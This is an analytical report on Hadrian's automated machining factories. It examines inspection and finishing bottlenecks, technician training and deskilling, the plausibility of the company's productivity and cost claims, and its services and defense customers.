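Running machines overnight creates a lot of measuring. If each bracket takes six minutes on the CMM, the 37 brackets one machine makes overnight would take 3.7 hours, and ten machines' output would take 37 hours. The factory can buy more CMMs, measure only a sample, or run the CMMs without people as well. A more even flow of parts also helps. Techspex's *Pallets Provoke a State of Flow* reports that pallet systems relieved the quality department at a shop called Continental, which had long blamed late deliveries on the later stages of production.

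Hadrian's job advertisement *CMM Programmer* describes fully automated cells for its coordinate measuring machines (CMMs), designed to run "lights-out", meaning with nobody present. If such a cell measures brackets as they come off the machine, it can catch a fault on the fifth one instead of leaving all 37 to be checked in the morning. The advertisement shows what the cells are designed to do, but not how often they run all night without human help.

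People still write the CMM's instructions. The programmer uses PC-DMIS, a commercial software package from Hexagon, to choose where the probe touches and how it moves. The programmer also interprets the tolerances on the drawing, resolves discrepancies, designs the inspection fixtures and helps test unusual shapes with custom probes. An older Hadrian advertisement, also titled *CMM Programmer*, lists PC-DMIS automation tools and a robotic cell, but the programmer must also write instructions for technicians to measure parts by hand. The job in Hadrian's *Machining Quality Specialist / Inspector* advertisement involves both a "roboticized CMM" and manual and visual checks.

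### Records, coatings and waiting

Aerospace customers need proof that a part meets its requirements. Employers in the field commonly ask for experience with the standards AS9100 and AS9102, as Tekever's *CMM Metrology Technician & Programmer* does. AS9100 covers a company's quality system, and AS9102 covers first article inspection, in which the supplier checks an early part from a new process against every requirement on the drawing and records the results.

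When a part fails inspection, an inspector writes a nonconformance report, and an authorized person decides whether to scrap the part, repair it or ask the customer to accept it. If the bore of the thirty-first bracket measures 19.988 millimeters, which is too small, a machinist may be able to repair it by enlarging the hole. A part with an oversized hole is usually scrapped. The *Quality Specialist* listing on the job board of Lux Capital, a Hadrian investor, includes writing these reports, verifying CMM results and preparing shipping documents among the job's duties.

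Many parts also need finishing. At Hadrian, technicians mark serial numbers with lasers or ink, make small repairs by hand, and send some parts to outside companies for further processing, then inspect those parts again when they come back. Aluminum is often anodized, which grows a hard layer of oxide on the surface. If the layer adds 5 microns to the wall of the bore, the hole becomes 10 microns narrower, as it would with a worn tool. The finisher has to mask the bore, or the programmer has to make it larger to begin with.

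This helps explain why quality control and finishing can take up to 90% of the lead time, as Rudansky and colleagues report. Say the bracket order takes one working day to prepare, one night to cut, one day to measure, eight days at an outside finisher and one day for final checks and paperwork. Counting the night as a day, that is 12 days, ten of them for inspection and finishing. Doubling the cutting speed would save four hours. Halving the finisher's queue would save most of a week, but Hadrian doesn't control that queue unless it brings the work in-house.

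### Robots are not always AI

In *What We Build*, Hadrian calls Opus "AI-powered," a label that covers several technologies. Fixed automation repeats steps that a person has programmed. A robot arm can move in more ways than a conveyor, but it may follow an equally fixed program. Machine learning software instead derives its rules from examples.

Much of the overnight work needs no machine learning. Hadrian's *Electrical Controls Engineer* (2026) describes a job programming the robotic machining cells with Siemens software for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that have run factory equipment for decades. These controllers follow rules like "if the door is open and the clamp is empty, load a blank".

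| Step | What Hadrian is known to use |
|---|---|
| Reading drawings | Machine learning |
| Loading machines | Robot arms and programmed controllers |
| Cutting | CNC machines following G-code |
| Tracking tool wear | Laser measurement |
| Measuring dimensions | CMMs following PC-DMIS programs, some in robotic cells |
| Checking surfaces and making small repairs | People |

Hadrian may use machine learning in more of these steps than it has disclosed, for instance to predict when a tool will break. It also builds production lines for particular customers, and according to Hadrian's *Automation Controls Engineer*, these include machine vision (cameras and software that analyzes their images). Some machine vision uses learned models, and some uses fixed rules, for example to measure the distance between two edges.

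Learned models are more useful where the rules are hard to write down. An engineer can specify the exact width of a bore in a CMM program, but defining every scratch or stain that a customer would reject is much harder. Other manufacturers already use AI for visual inspection. Robotics & Automation News' *Pailton Engineering expands factory automation with cobots and AI inspection systems* (2026) reports that Pailton, a British maker of steering systems, has bought three AI vision systems. Hadrian may also be moving toward AI inspection. In August 2026, it was advertising a job, *Automation Engineer, Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2026), to automate the search for hidden flaws, which inspectors look for with methods such as X-rays and ultrasound.

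## What work is left for people, and can newcomers learn it in 30 days?

Hadrian aims to automate 70-80% of the work in its factories and gives the rest to people, many of whom are new to manufacturing. The company says it can train these factory technicians in 30 days or less. That is believable for the simpler work before and after cutting, but the people who program the machines, set them up and work out why a part has failed still need years of experience.

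### Simplify first, then automate

In an August 2024 interview with Rudansky and colleagues, Power said that the first thing Hadrian builds for any task "is not automation, it's simplification". Five or six experts work with a group of software engineers to build a tool that lets a beginner do the task the same way every time. The task may take as long as before. Once everyone follows the same steps, the engineers can automate them a few at a time.

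A skilled machinist knows that the boring tool for the bracket's 20-millimeter hole bends slightly away from the wall as it cuts, and sets the tip a couple of microns wide to compensate. The first version of the software might tell a technician which tool to fetch and what reading to look for on the presetter. If the reading is between 10.001 and 10.003 millimeters, the tool is ready. If not, the technician turns the adjusting screw and measures again, and after three failures calls an engineer. The technician doesn't need to know why the target isn't exactly 10. A later version could take the reading straight from the presetter, and a still later one could turn the screw.

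Much of this work falls to trainers. In Hadrian's job advertisement *Training Specialist*, the role includes breaking all shop-floor work into procedures and tasks, with "if/then" logic for finding the cause of a problem. Hadrian's advertisement for a job in Mesa, *Production Learning and Certification Specialist*, describes a scenario in which a new process arrives on Monday, the first crew is trained by Tuesday and every shift is working to standard by Friday. This is a recruiting pitch, but it shows the pace Hadrian wants.

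Power's reason for stopping at 70-80% automation is that automating every part of the factory would take a decade. Rough arithmetic supports him. If a technician spends 100 minutes a day clamping parts, at $30 an hour including benefits, that work costs about $12,500 a year. Two engineers at $200,000 a year, working for five years to automate it, would cost $2 million. One factory would need 160 years to recover that money, but twenty factories would need only eight, so it may make sense to automate more as the company grows. Some jobs may stay manual regardless. An older *Training Specialist* advertisement from Hadrian mentions high-precision finishing work with "no automation potential".

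The target is also vague. In March 2026 Power told reporters that he wanted the Alabama factory to be "about 80 percent automated", according to Breaking Defense (2026), but he didn't say what the 80% measures. If software and robots take over eight of ten steps, but the other two account for half the labor, the factory still needs half as many people as before.

### What technicians do

Hadrian does not ask for industry experience in its current advertisement for first-shift technicians in Mesa. New technicians usually join Central Operations, the team that handles the work before and after machining, and rotate through five stations: preparing metal, assembling tools, marking parts, shipping and receiving, and rework.

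On the bracket order, one technician might spend a whole day preparing for the overnight run, and another might spend a day working on the finished brackets. The work is repetitive, and technicians have to sit or stand for long periods and lift up to 50 pounds.

The entry-level job may have narrowed. In an older advertisement, Hadrian also expected technicians to operate the CMM and to run cutting machines under the guidance of engineers and programmers. The Mesa advertisement mentions neither task. In May 2026, Hadrian advertised separately for people to set up and operate CNC machines, and asked for CNC machining experience.

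Other specialists take over when something is wrong with a part. Suppose the CMM measures a bracket's bore as oval. The quality inspector verifies the measurement and sets the part aside. The CMM programmer checks that the probe is working correctly. The manufacturing engineer, whose job is to find the causes of defects, works out that the clamps are squeezing the bracket. The CAM programmer then redesigns the fixture, and the machine operator gets new instructions. In a small machine shop, one experienced machinist might do all of this in a morning.

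Pay reflects the division. American Compass' *Case Study*, a conservative think tank's profile of Hadrian's training, reports that every technician starts at $18-20 an hour, regardless of experience. The other figures below come from Hadrian's job advertisements, including *Manufacturing Engineer, Production* (2026).

| Job | Main work | Experience required | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory technician | Preparing metal and tools; marking, shipping and reworking parts | None | $18-20 an hour (American Compass) |
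| CNC operator | Setting up and running cutting machines | CNC machining | Not stated |
| Quality inspector | Checking first parts and CMM reports; handling rejects | At least 1 year in inspection (second-shift listing) | $28-39 an hour (Hadrian) |
| CMM programmer | Writing measuring programs | At least 2 years with PC-DMIS | $83,000-164,000 a year (Hadrian) |
| Manufacturing engineer | Turning customer requirements into instructions; fixing the causes of defects | Degree and 4-6 years, or at least 5-6 years without one | $89,000-145,000 a year (Hadrian) |
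| CAM programmer | Planning cuts and designing fixtures | Programming CNC machines for high-precision parts | $100,000-180,000 a year in Los Angeles (Hadrian) |

A technician on $20 an hour earns about $41,600 a year for full-time work, well under half the bottom of the Los Angeles range for CAM programmers. In Mesa, where Hadrian has advertised several levels of the programming job together, the range starts at $65,000. California's minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90 an hour, so technicians there start only $1 to $3 above it. Inspectors earn more. In June 2026 Howmet Aerospace, a large aerospace supplier, advertised an inspection job in Torrance at $21-30 an hour (*Quality Inspector III*, 2026), although the duties may differ.

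Pay in Alabama sounds much higher in early reports. 256 Today's *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant* cites a local development authority's estimate of $35.24 an hour, but that is an average over 888 jobs and a poor guide to what a beginner will earn.

### What the 30 days cover

In 2022 Power told CNBC that people hired from Chick-fil-A or Walmart were "making spaceflight hardware within 30 days", as quoted by FOCUS Investment Banking (2022). Hadrian now claims on its website only that Opus helps to train factory technicians in that time (Hadrian). Both claims can be true, because someone who saws the metal and marks the serial number helps to make a rocket part, but the older wording is easy to mistake for a claim about machinists.

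American Compass gives the fullest account of the training. New technicians spend their first 30 days rotating through the main stations and taking required classes on skills such as measuring and reading blueprints. They report to a member of the training team, who works with them on the shop floor. Technicians then typically move to a job under a production supervisor.

So the 30 days are an introduction, and Hadrian has not published what technicians can do at the end of them. According to the *Training Specialist* advertisement, new trainers start on the shop floor as technicians, and Hadrian expects them to become certified on at least two stations in their first 90 days. They have other things to learn in that time, but the target suggests that a month is enough to become useful at one or two stations, and probably not enough to master all five.

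A machinist's apprenticeship in the United States typically takes about four years, or 8,000 hours, whereas 30 days contain roughly 170 working hours. In NDC's *Machining Technician*, a British apprenticeship, trainees spend three days a week in their first two years developing skills such as milling and turning. Apprentices learn to set up and adjust several kinds of machine for complex, precise work, while a Hadrian technician learns to follow a procedure that someone with those skills has already worked out.

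If the training works as described, Hadrian needs fewer people with long training for each part it makes, but it still needs some. Power told Rudansky and colleagues that none of the factory roles required an expert any longer, "apart from operations leadership or when something goes wrong". Things go wrong often enough in machining to make that a large exception. Hadrian was still looking for experienced operators in May 2026. It may not yet have simplified the work on its newer kinds of machine, in which case it will need a new group of experts each time it adds a process.

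Careful hiring could explain some of the results. Hadrian chose 45 technicians from 893 applicants in 2025, according to American Compass, or about one in 20. Filling all 350 planned jobs in Mesa at that rate would take nearly 7,000 applicants. If Hadrian has to hire less selectively, 30 days may no longer be enough to train newcomers.

Teaching probably matters as much as the software. The training team has 11 full-time staff, about one for every four technicians hired in 2025. Half of the trainers have backgrounds in teaching, and others come from the military and fast food. Mike Stopper, who leads training in Los Angeles, used to teach marksmanship in the Marine Corps. The hardest lessons are often about work in general, such as why it matters to arrive on time. Hadrian also recruits through local high schools and offers students paid summer internships, although staff told American Compass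 that winning the schools' trust took a lot of effort.

Hadrian has published no figures comparing scrap and rework between new and experienced technicians, or showing how many newcomers pass certification by day 30 and still work at the company a year later. A convincing test of the claim that newcomers can learn the work in 30 days would need both.

### What workers say

There isn't much independent evidence from employees. In June 2026, Glassdoor's *Hadrian reviews* showed an average rating of 3.6 out of 5 from 14 anonymous reviews, and 54% of reviewers would recommend the company to a friend. Some of the reviewers work on software, so the average is weak evidence of what a technician's job is like.

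One reviewer that month thought Hadrian paid people less than they were worth, but found this fair "considering everything is taught here" (Glassdoor's *Great idea, horrible execution* (2025), a page that also shows later reviews). A much angrier review, Glassdoor's *Chaotic* (2025), describes disorganized work, favoritism and concerns about fire safety, and warns that recruiters make jobs sound better than they are. A single anonymous complaint can't establish that a factory is unsafe. Injury rates and inspection records would be much stronger evidence about safety, and turnover figures would be much stronger evidence about whether people find the job worth keeping.

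### A way into skilled work, or a narrower job?

Hadrian's supporters see the technician job as a way into an industry that has been hard to enter. Many small shops can't spare an experienced machinist to teach beginners. When investing in the company in 2022, Boyle described a secondary mission of teaching machining to young people with basic technical skills and giving them meaningful work. Brian Rocco, a technician who previously worked in construction, told American Compass that Hadrian had "opened so many doors".

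The less flattering view is that Hadrian is removing much of the skill from a craft. Power himself told Rudansky and colleagues that the company was "massively, but not completely, deskilling" the work. The *Training Specialist* advertisement says that trainers should rapidly reduce the "cost per labor unit". If a new technician needs 170 hours of training, replacing one costs Hadrian about $3,400 in wages plus the trainers' time. A machinist with ten years' experience is much harder to replace and so has more bargaining power.

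Scholars have argued about this for decades, often using machine tools as the example. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers cheapen labor by separating the planning of work from doing it. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), compared numerical control with an earlier rival, record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the programming office. But factories still needed skilled operators because programs contained mistakes and tools wore out.

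More recent research is more hopeful. *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007), a study of American valve makers by the economists Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, found that plants wanted more technical and problem-solving skill from their machine operators after adopting new computer-controlled equipment. Hadrian's advertisements fit both accounts, because they seek experienced operators and programmers as well as technicians who will "follow rigid training procedures".

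Hadrian's job requirements leave room for technicians to move up. The CMM programmer's job requires a high school diploma and experience, and the engineering job is open to people without a degree. A technician who learned inspection could plausibly become an inspector, then a CMM programmer, and roughly double their pay. The older *Training Specialist* advertisement describes building an "in-house trade school". However, in a 2024 advertisement, Hadrian warned technicians that it did not guarantee a move to another station or team in their first year, and it has not disclosed how many have been promoted since.

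Forbes reported in 2024 that all of Hadrian's workers received equity, according to 256 Today, and the company has said that every employee at its Alabama plant will own stock. Owning stock gives technicians a reason to welcome automation, since they would share in the profits from it even if it changed their jobs.

The value of the stock depends on the size of the grants, which Hadrian has not disclosed. If a technician received $5,000 of stock over four years, it would add about 60 cents an hour to their pay, based on the stock's value when granted. The stock could become worth much more if the company succeeds, but shares in a private company are hard to sell, so technicians can't count on them for rent in the meantime. A small shareholding also gives a technician little say over which tasks Hadrian automates next.

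## How much faster and cheaper are the factories, on the evidence?

Hadrian says it makes parts ten times faster than its competitors and at half the cost. Its factories may well be more productive than ordinary machine shops, if only because the machines keep cutting after most of the workers have gone home. It is unclear how much more productive they are, because nearly all the figures come from the company, several conflict, and no customer seems to have published results that would settle the question.

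### What the company claims

| Date | Claim | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Three to four times more efficient, with ten times as the goal | "Industry standard" | Hadrian, in Rudansky and colleagues |
| February 2024 | Five or six machines per person | Two people per machine | Hadrian, in Rudansky and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Parts made 10 times faster, at half the cost | Competitors | Hadrian, in Breaking Defense |
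| August 2024 | Four times the uptime with 10% of the labor | What is "normally required" | Hadrian, in Breaking Defense |
| August 2024 | Uptime of 75-80% | 30% in aerospace manufacturing | Power, in Rudansky and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Workers ten times more efficient | No figure given | Power, in testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform |
| Mid-2025 | About ten machines per operator | Two people per machine | Rudansky and colleagues |
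| October 2025 (date of report) | 40% more efficient | Existing suppliers of equivalent parts | Hadrian, in Rudansky and colleagues |
| October 2025 (date of report) | 10,000 unique parts a month in Torrance | No figure given | Rudansky and colleagues |

The congressional testimony carries the most formal weight because Power gave it under oath. According to the House Committee's official record, Power said Hadrian was "making the American work force ten times more efficient". Power did not define "efficient" or give a baseline in the opening statement. A little later, Power described tenfold productivity as something the company was "built to do", which sounds more like an aim than a measurement.

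The tenfold figure may be imprecise. Power also told the subcommittee that "100 percent" of Hadrian's workforce had never set foot in a factory before joining, which can't be true of a company that hires experienced inspectors and programmers. Hadrian's more careful claim, quoted by Rudansky and colleagues, is that less than 10% of its manufacturing team had been inside a machine shop before their interview.

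Hadrian (2025) also reported "10x year-over-year growth" in its July 2025 funding announcement, but this figure doesn't measure productivity, because a company can grow tenfold by buying ten times as many machines.

### What counts as uptime?

The uptime claim is broadly believable. PAWA-Tech, the Hermle customer with the robot-fed machine, doubled its cutting time. The same gain would take an ordinary shop from 30% to 60%, and prepared pallets and spare tools could plausibly add more.

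But uptime is a share of available time, and Hadrian has not said what it counts as available. If a shop is open 40 hours a week and its machine cuts for 30 of them, its uptime is 75% of opening hours but only 18% of the 168 hours in the week. For Hadrian, the middle of Power's range, 77.5%, could mean 130 hours of cutting a week, which would be impressive, or 31, which would be about the same as the 40-hour shop.

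The claim of "four times the uptime" can't be based on a normal figure of 30%, because that would mean 120% uptime. If 77.5% is four times the normal figure, then normal is about 19%, or 32 hours in a 168-hour week. That would fit a single-shift shop, so Hadrian may have compared itself with different shops on different occasions. In that case, its most favorable figures shouldn't be combined as if they came from the same comparison.

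Uptime also includes time spent making bad parts, so manufacturers often use a stricter measure called overall equipment effectiveness. It multiplies the share of time a machine runs by its speed relative to plan and by the share of its parts that are good. A machine with 77.5% uptime that runs at 90% of its planned speed and makes 95% good parts scores 66%. Hadrian does not appear to have published such a score.

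### How much work does each person get done?

The labor claims are easier to test against each other. An ordinary shop with two people per machine and 30% uptime has 0.15 working machines per person:

0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15

Hadrian's 2024 figures, taking the middle of each range, give 4.3:

5.5 × 0.775 = 4.3

That is 28 times as many. With ten machines per operator, as in mid-2025, the figure rises to 52 times. Yet in February 2024, when Hadrian already claimed five or six machines per person, it said it was only three to four times as efficient as the industry standard. In 2025, Power told Congress the figure was ten times.

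The most likely explanation is that the machine ratio leaves out most of the staff. Suppose ten operators look after 55 machines, of which about 43 are cutting at any time. If the factory gets ten times as much machine work per employee as an ordinary shop, it employs about 28 people, or 18 besides those ten operators. If the true gain is 3.5 times, it employs about 81, or 71 besides the ten. Hadrian certainly employs many such people, from technicians to software engineers, and a second shift of operators would also count among them.

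The 28-fold advantage also depends on the baseline of two people per machine. Buteau's *Lessons from Chris Power* summarizes a 2024 TechCrunch interview in which Power compared four to six machines per worker with one expert per machine. A baseline of one person per machine would halve the advantage to 14-fold. The two-person figure may include everyone in the shop. A typical shop with 13 workers would then have six or seven machines, which seems reasonable. Comparing all of that shop's staff with only Hadrian's operators would greatly overstate Hadrian's advantage.

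Even the rise to ten machines per operator is uncertain. Rudansky and colleagues give the figure as ten machines per operator in one passage and ten robots per human in others. A cell with one robot arm and one CNC machine has one machine tool but could generously be counted as two robots, so some of the apparent improvement since 2024 could come from a change in what was counted.

Revenue per employee is a rough check on productivity across the whole staff. Industry statistics from Mewayz imply about $205,000 in receipts per machine-shop worker. If Hadrian's staff were ten times as productive and sold parts at half the usual price, the company would take in about $1 million per person. Rudansky and colleagues report expected revenue of $30 million for 2024 and a staff of about 130 in October 2025, or about $230,000 per person. The dates don't match, and some of those employees were preparing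 for factories that hadn't opened, so this is weak evidence about how well the Torrance factory runs. Still, at half the usual price, a tenfold productivity gain across 130 people would bring in more than $130 million a year.

### What do 10,000 unique parts show?

"Unique parts" sounds like 10,000 different designs a month. If all of them were new and each took two hours to program, programming would take 20,000 hours a month. A full-time programmer works about 160 hours a month, so Hadrian would need 125 programmers, nearly as many people as it employed in total. The figure must include many repeat orders or count individual pieces, unless most designs need far less programming than the "couple of hours" that Rudansky and colleagues report.

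If the monthly total counts pieces, the number of machines needed to reach it depends heavily on how difficult the parts are. A machine that runs for 77.5% of a 30-day month works for 558 hours, enough to make about 2,800 of the satellite maker's brackets at 12 minutes each. Four machines could therefore produce 10,000. If each part took five hours to cut, the same output would need about 90 machines. Without the number of machines and the average cutting time, the monthly total measures size but is little help in judging efficiency.

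### Ten times faster at what?

Customers care most about lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving the parts. Rudansky and colleagues report that a typical shop takes 4 to 16 weeks and that Hadrian claims 1 to 3. At the midpoints of those ranges, Hadrian would be five times faster. Its partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, announced in June 2023, had the more modest goal of cutting lead times by up to half.

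A tenfold gain is more plausible for single tasks than for whole orders. Hadrian's software is meant to cut a 20-hour job to two hours, but the order still has to wait for the slow steps. The bracket order takes 12 working days, which is about four times faster than a ten-week order (50 working days). To be ten times faster, Hadrian would have to deliver in five days, but the outside finisher alone takes eight.

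Hadrian's deliveries may also have been fast because its factory was new and had room. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and jobs arriving at random, the average wait is

wait = job time × load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of capacity in use. At 50% load, a job waits about as long as it takes to do. At 90%, it waits nine times as long. So a half-full factory can have a ninefold advantage in waiting time over a busy one with identical equipment. (An ordinary shop can be fully booked while its machines sit idle for 70% of the time, because it lacks people to set them up.)

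In August 2024, Breaking Defense reported that the Torrance factory had enough capacity for the parts Hadrian expected to make that year. Power had predicted in February that the factory would be full by the end of 2024 or early 2025. Interchangeable machines should help Hadrian keep making parts quickly when the factory is full. Comparing lead times from before and after Torrance filled up would show how much they help.

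### What does higher uptime do to the cost?

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 a year to own, including interest. At 30% uptime, it works 2,628 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the capital cost per working hour is about $38. At 77.5% uptime, it works 6,789 hours and the capital cost per working hour is about $15, or 61% less.

That saving applies only to the machine. Here is how it might affect a part that costs an ordinary shop $100 to make, using invented figures:

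| Cost | Ordinary shop | With higher uptime | With higher uptime and 90% less operator labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $20 | $8 | $8 |
| Operators | $30 | $30 | $3 |
| Quoting, programming and setup | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Metal | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Inspection and finishing | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$100** | **$88** | **$61** |

Higher uptime alone saves 12%. Adding a very large cut in operator labor brings the saving to 39%. To halve the cost, Hadrian would also have to save $11 of the $35 spent on preparation, inspection and finishing. Its software is meant to do that kind of work, so halving the cost is possible on these assumptions.

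But the table leaves out the cost of the automation. If robots and storage add 50% to the price of each machine, the saving in capital cost per hour drops from 61% to 42%. Machines that run day and night may also wear out sooner. Software adds another cost. Ten engineers at $200,000 each would add about $17 to every part if the factory made 120,000 a year, which is more than the saving from higher uptime. If ten such factories shared the same engineers, that would fall to less than $2 a part, so Hadrian's costs depend heavily on how far it expands.

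The company's own cost claims differ as well. "Half the cost" would mean that a $100 part costs $50. "40% more efficient" could mean that it costs $60, or that the same money buys 40% more parts, so each costs about $71. It is also unclear whether "half the cost" refers to what Hadrian spends or what the customer pays. Hadrian doesn't publish its prices, and a company with plenty of investors' money can sell parts for less than they cost to make.

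The price of metal limits how cheap Hadrian's parts can be, however efficient its factories are. Power told the House subcommittee that a block of aluminum in the United States could cost twice as much as the finished component shipped from China. If so, Hadrian could not match the Chinese price even if machining cost nothing. Power blamed Chinese subsidies but gave no data for the comparison. Any such gap matters less in defense work, where Hadrian's rivals are mostly other American shops that buy similar metal at similar prices.

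### How soon do new factories perform this well?

Hadrian also said in July 2025 that it built its factories to go online in under six months. Manufacturing Today's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to scale US defense manufacturing* estimates that the Alabama submarine-parts factory will reach full-rate production roughly 18 to 24 months after the start of the project. The two figures can both be right, because a factory can begin cutting metal long before it makes qualified parts at its planned volume. The longer figure matters more to a Navy program waiting for those parts.

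The uptime and labor claims from 2024 describe Hadrian's early factories in California, and new sites may not match them at first. In February 2024, Power predicted that about 30% of what had worked in the Torrance factory would stop working when Hadrian copied it, because the software would be missing steps that someone in Torrance had been doing by hand. Power expected fixing this to take three months.

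### What do people outside the company say?

The most relevant customer statement comes from Lockheed Martin, which agreed in December 2025 to work with Hadrian on missile parts. Tom Carrubba, who runs production operations for its missile business, called the project "a key enabler" for raising output. Lockheed, a large and experienced buyer, evidently thinks the technology is worth trying. But Carrubba was describing what Lockheed expected, and the announcement included no measured results.

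Repeat business would be better evidence. Power told Breaking Defense that customers start awarding large production contracts very quickly after trying Hadrian once or twice. If so, the early parts were probably good enough and arrived soon enough. But customers might also come back because their other suppliers are closing, even if Hadrian is only as good as an ordinary shop.

Press coverage adds less evidence than its volume suggests. In August 2024, Forbes ran the headline "This High-Tech Factory Makes Parts For Rockets And Fighter Jets 10 Times Faster". Hadrian includes the article in its list of coverage about the company, which runs to March 2026. Most of the titles on the list are about funding, partnerships or interviews with Power, and none mentions delivery records, uptime or defects.

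ProPublica was more skeptical in November 2026, describing Hadrian as having a "largely untested track record". It reviewed documents showing that Pentagon staff had raised concerns about whether the company could expand and hire fast enough. Those concerns are about growth and don't show how well the existing factories run.

An audit that the Pentagon's inspector general opened that month is unlikely to show how much faster or cheaper the factories are. *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (Dewey, 2026) reports that the audit will examine whether the department followed the rules, including its controls against improper influence, when it issued contracts, loans and other awards. Whether a company won a contract properly does not show whether it delivers on time or makes good parts. An AS9100 quality audit also would not show whether Hadrian's parts cost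 half as much as a competitor's.

Hadrian does not appear to have published any of these measurements:

- the share of orders it delivers complete and on time
- the share of parts that pass inspection the first time, and the share it scraps or reworks
- uptime for each type of machine, with a definition of available time
- total labor hours per good part, including programmers, inspectors and software staff
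- the full cost of a part, including automation and software

Some customers probably already have the data for a fair test. A prime contractor that has moved a part to Hadrian from a supplier that was closing knows what it paid each of them, how long each took, and how many parts it rejected from each. Results for a few dozen such parts, including the ones that went badly, would be much better evidence than any claim Hadrian has made so far.

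## What does Hadrian sell, and who buys it?

Hadrian sells machined parts, dedicated production cells and whole factories, and it manages purchasing from other machine shops. Its customers are mostly defense and space companies. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril are the best known, although little is public about what each buys. In March 2026, the Army and the Navy each announced an agreement with Hadrian.

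### From single parts to whole factories

Hadrian started by making parts to order, like the satellite maker's 40 brackets, though orders can be larger. It owns the machines and loses money if they stand idle. Power told Breaking Defense in August 2024 that 80% of revenue came from production contracts lasting three to seven years. The total was small, since Hadrian had taken in only $3 million the year before. A long contract also may not guarantee much work, because many supply agreements fix a price and leave the quantity to later orders. Hadrian has not disclosed whether its contracts work this way.

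Hadrian's Manufacturing-as-a-Service lets a customer that needs steady output reserve a cell for machining or inspection, either in Hadrian's factory or in the customer's own. Under Factories-as-a-Service, Hadrian designs and runs a plant for one customer's components, assemblies or finished products. When Hadrian launched this second service in July 2025, Power said that customers wanted it to "handle all of the manufacturing, not just precision components", according to Breaking Defense's *Manufacturing startup Hadrian to expand to Arizona* (2025). Hadrian also offered to work inside a customer's existing factory and improve a production process there. Power had earlier raised the possibility of joint ventures, according to Rudansky and colleagues.

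Hadrian has not published its contracts, so parts of this table are inferred from how each offer works.

| Offer | Building | Machines | Who probably loses if orders fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts to order | Hadrian's | Hadrian's | Hadrian |
| Dedicated cell | Hadrian's or the customer's | Not disclosed | Depends on any minimum payment |
| Factories-as-a-Service | Dedicated plant or the customer's | Varies by deal | Depends on any minimum payment |
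| Atlas (managed purchasing) | Outside suppliers' | Outside suppliers' | Mostly the suppliers |
| 3D printing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, describes Hadrian's pricing as usage-based, varying with the complexity, volume and material of each part. Without a minimum payment, a customer could stop ordering and leave Hadrian to pay for an idle production cell. But the terms for a dedicated factory may well differ from those for a single part.

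### Buying from other shops through Atlas

Hadrian's factories are poorly suited to making single prototypes. One bracket would require five hours of preparation for 12 minutes of cutting, and a startup might send a different design the next day. Hadrian often turned such customers away, according to SiliconANGLE's *Autonomous factory firm Hadrian buys Datum Source* (2024).

In August 2024, Hadrian bought Datum Source, a purchasing-software company with about 30 clients and 14 full-time staff. The software analyzes a part's CAD file and finds shops with suitable equipment, according to New Equipment Digest's *Former SpaceX Group Creates Efficient Supply Chain for Advanced Manufacturing*. Datum also handled outsourced purchasing for companies. The deal gave Hadrian access to more than 100 machine shops that could make small batches quickly, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's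 *Manufacturing Startup Hadrian Acquires Software Company Datum Source*. The software's users included the drone-boat maker Saronic and the spacecraft company Impulse Space, but they did not necessarily buy parts from Hadrian.

Five months later, Hadrian invited startups to test Atlas. Hadrian's *Join the invite-only beta for the Atlas Program* (2025) describes vetted suppliers combined with software that helps engineers make their designs easier to manufacture. Atlas probably builds on Datum, although the announcement doesn't mention the acquisition. Hadrian now advertises Atlas as "Supply Chain as a Service" and will manage everything from the first request for proposals to delivery, whether a customer needs a few early parts or every part in a product.

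Atlas is partly a way to find future factory customers. A startup can buy its first ten parts from an outside shop through Atlas, then move the work to Hadrian when it needs thousands. That could be convenient for the startup, but the shop does the difficult early work and may then lose the profitable orders to Hadrian, which introduced the customer. Hadrian was founded to replace small suppliers of this kind, and it now also becomes responsible for the parts they make.

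### 3D printing

In January 2026, Hadrian launched Hadrian Additive, a division for 3D printing, which builds a part in layers instead of cutting it from a block. According to *Factories-as-a-Service Startup Hadrian Launches Additive Manufacturing Division*, Matthew Parker, formerly of Nikon AM Synergy, runs the division, and Hadrian expected to make the service available that year.

Printing suits shapes that a cutter can't reach, such as curved cooling channels inside a rocket engine part. It can also replace some castings, which often take months to arrive. But printed metal is rarely accurate enough for a close fit. A printer accurate to a tenth of a millimeter could still miss the size of the bracket's bore by ten times the allowed error, so a CNC machine would have to finish the hole. Hadrian already has CNC machines, so it makes sense to offer both processes. Hadrian does not appear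 to have named a customer for its printing division.

### Who the customers are

In 2024, defense startups were Hadrian's largest customer group, followed by prime contractors and their first-tier suppliers. Defense made up about half of the business. Manufacturing Dive reported that by August 2026, Power was describing munitions and submarines as the top areas of focus.

**Lockheed Martin** has given the most detail. Its December 2025 agreement is for a cell at one of its missile plants, making parts for PAC-3 MSE interceptors for the Patriot air defense system, THAAD ballistic missile interceptors, the Precision Strike Missile, and GMLRS guided rockets. Lockheed Martin calls this factory-as-a-service, though a single cell better fits Hadrian's description of Manufacturing-as-a-Service. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two companies intend without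 committing either to a purchase. The announcement gives no price, number of machines, or start date.

Lockheed needs more parts. It delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, over 20% more than the year before, and agreed with the Pentagon in January 2026 to more than triple its capacity to make them (Lockheed Martin, 2026). A second agreement that month is meant to raise THAAD output from 96 interceptors a year to 400 (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

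Hadrian works with **RTX and Anduril**, Axios reported in August 2026. The Anduril partnership dates from 2023, and RTX's venture arm is also an investor in Hadrian. There is no public list of the parts or weapons involved in either relationship. Power has repeatedly declined to name customers, which is common in defense work, but outsiders therefore can't tell how much Hadrian would lose if its largest customer left.

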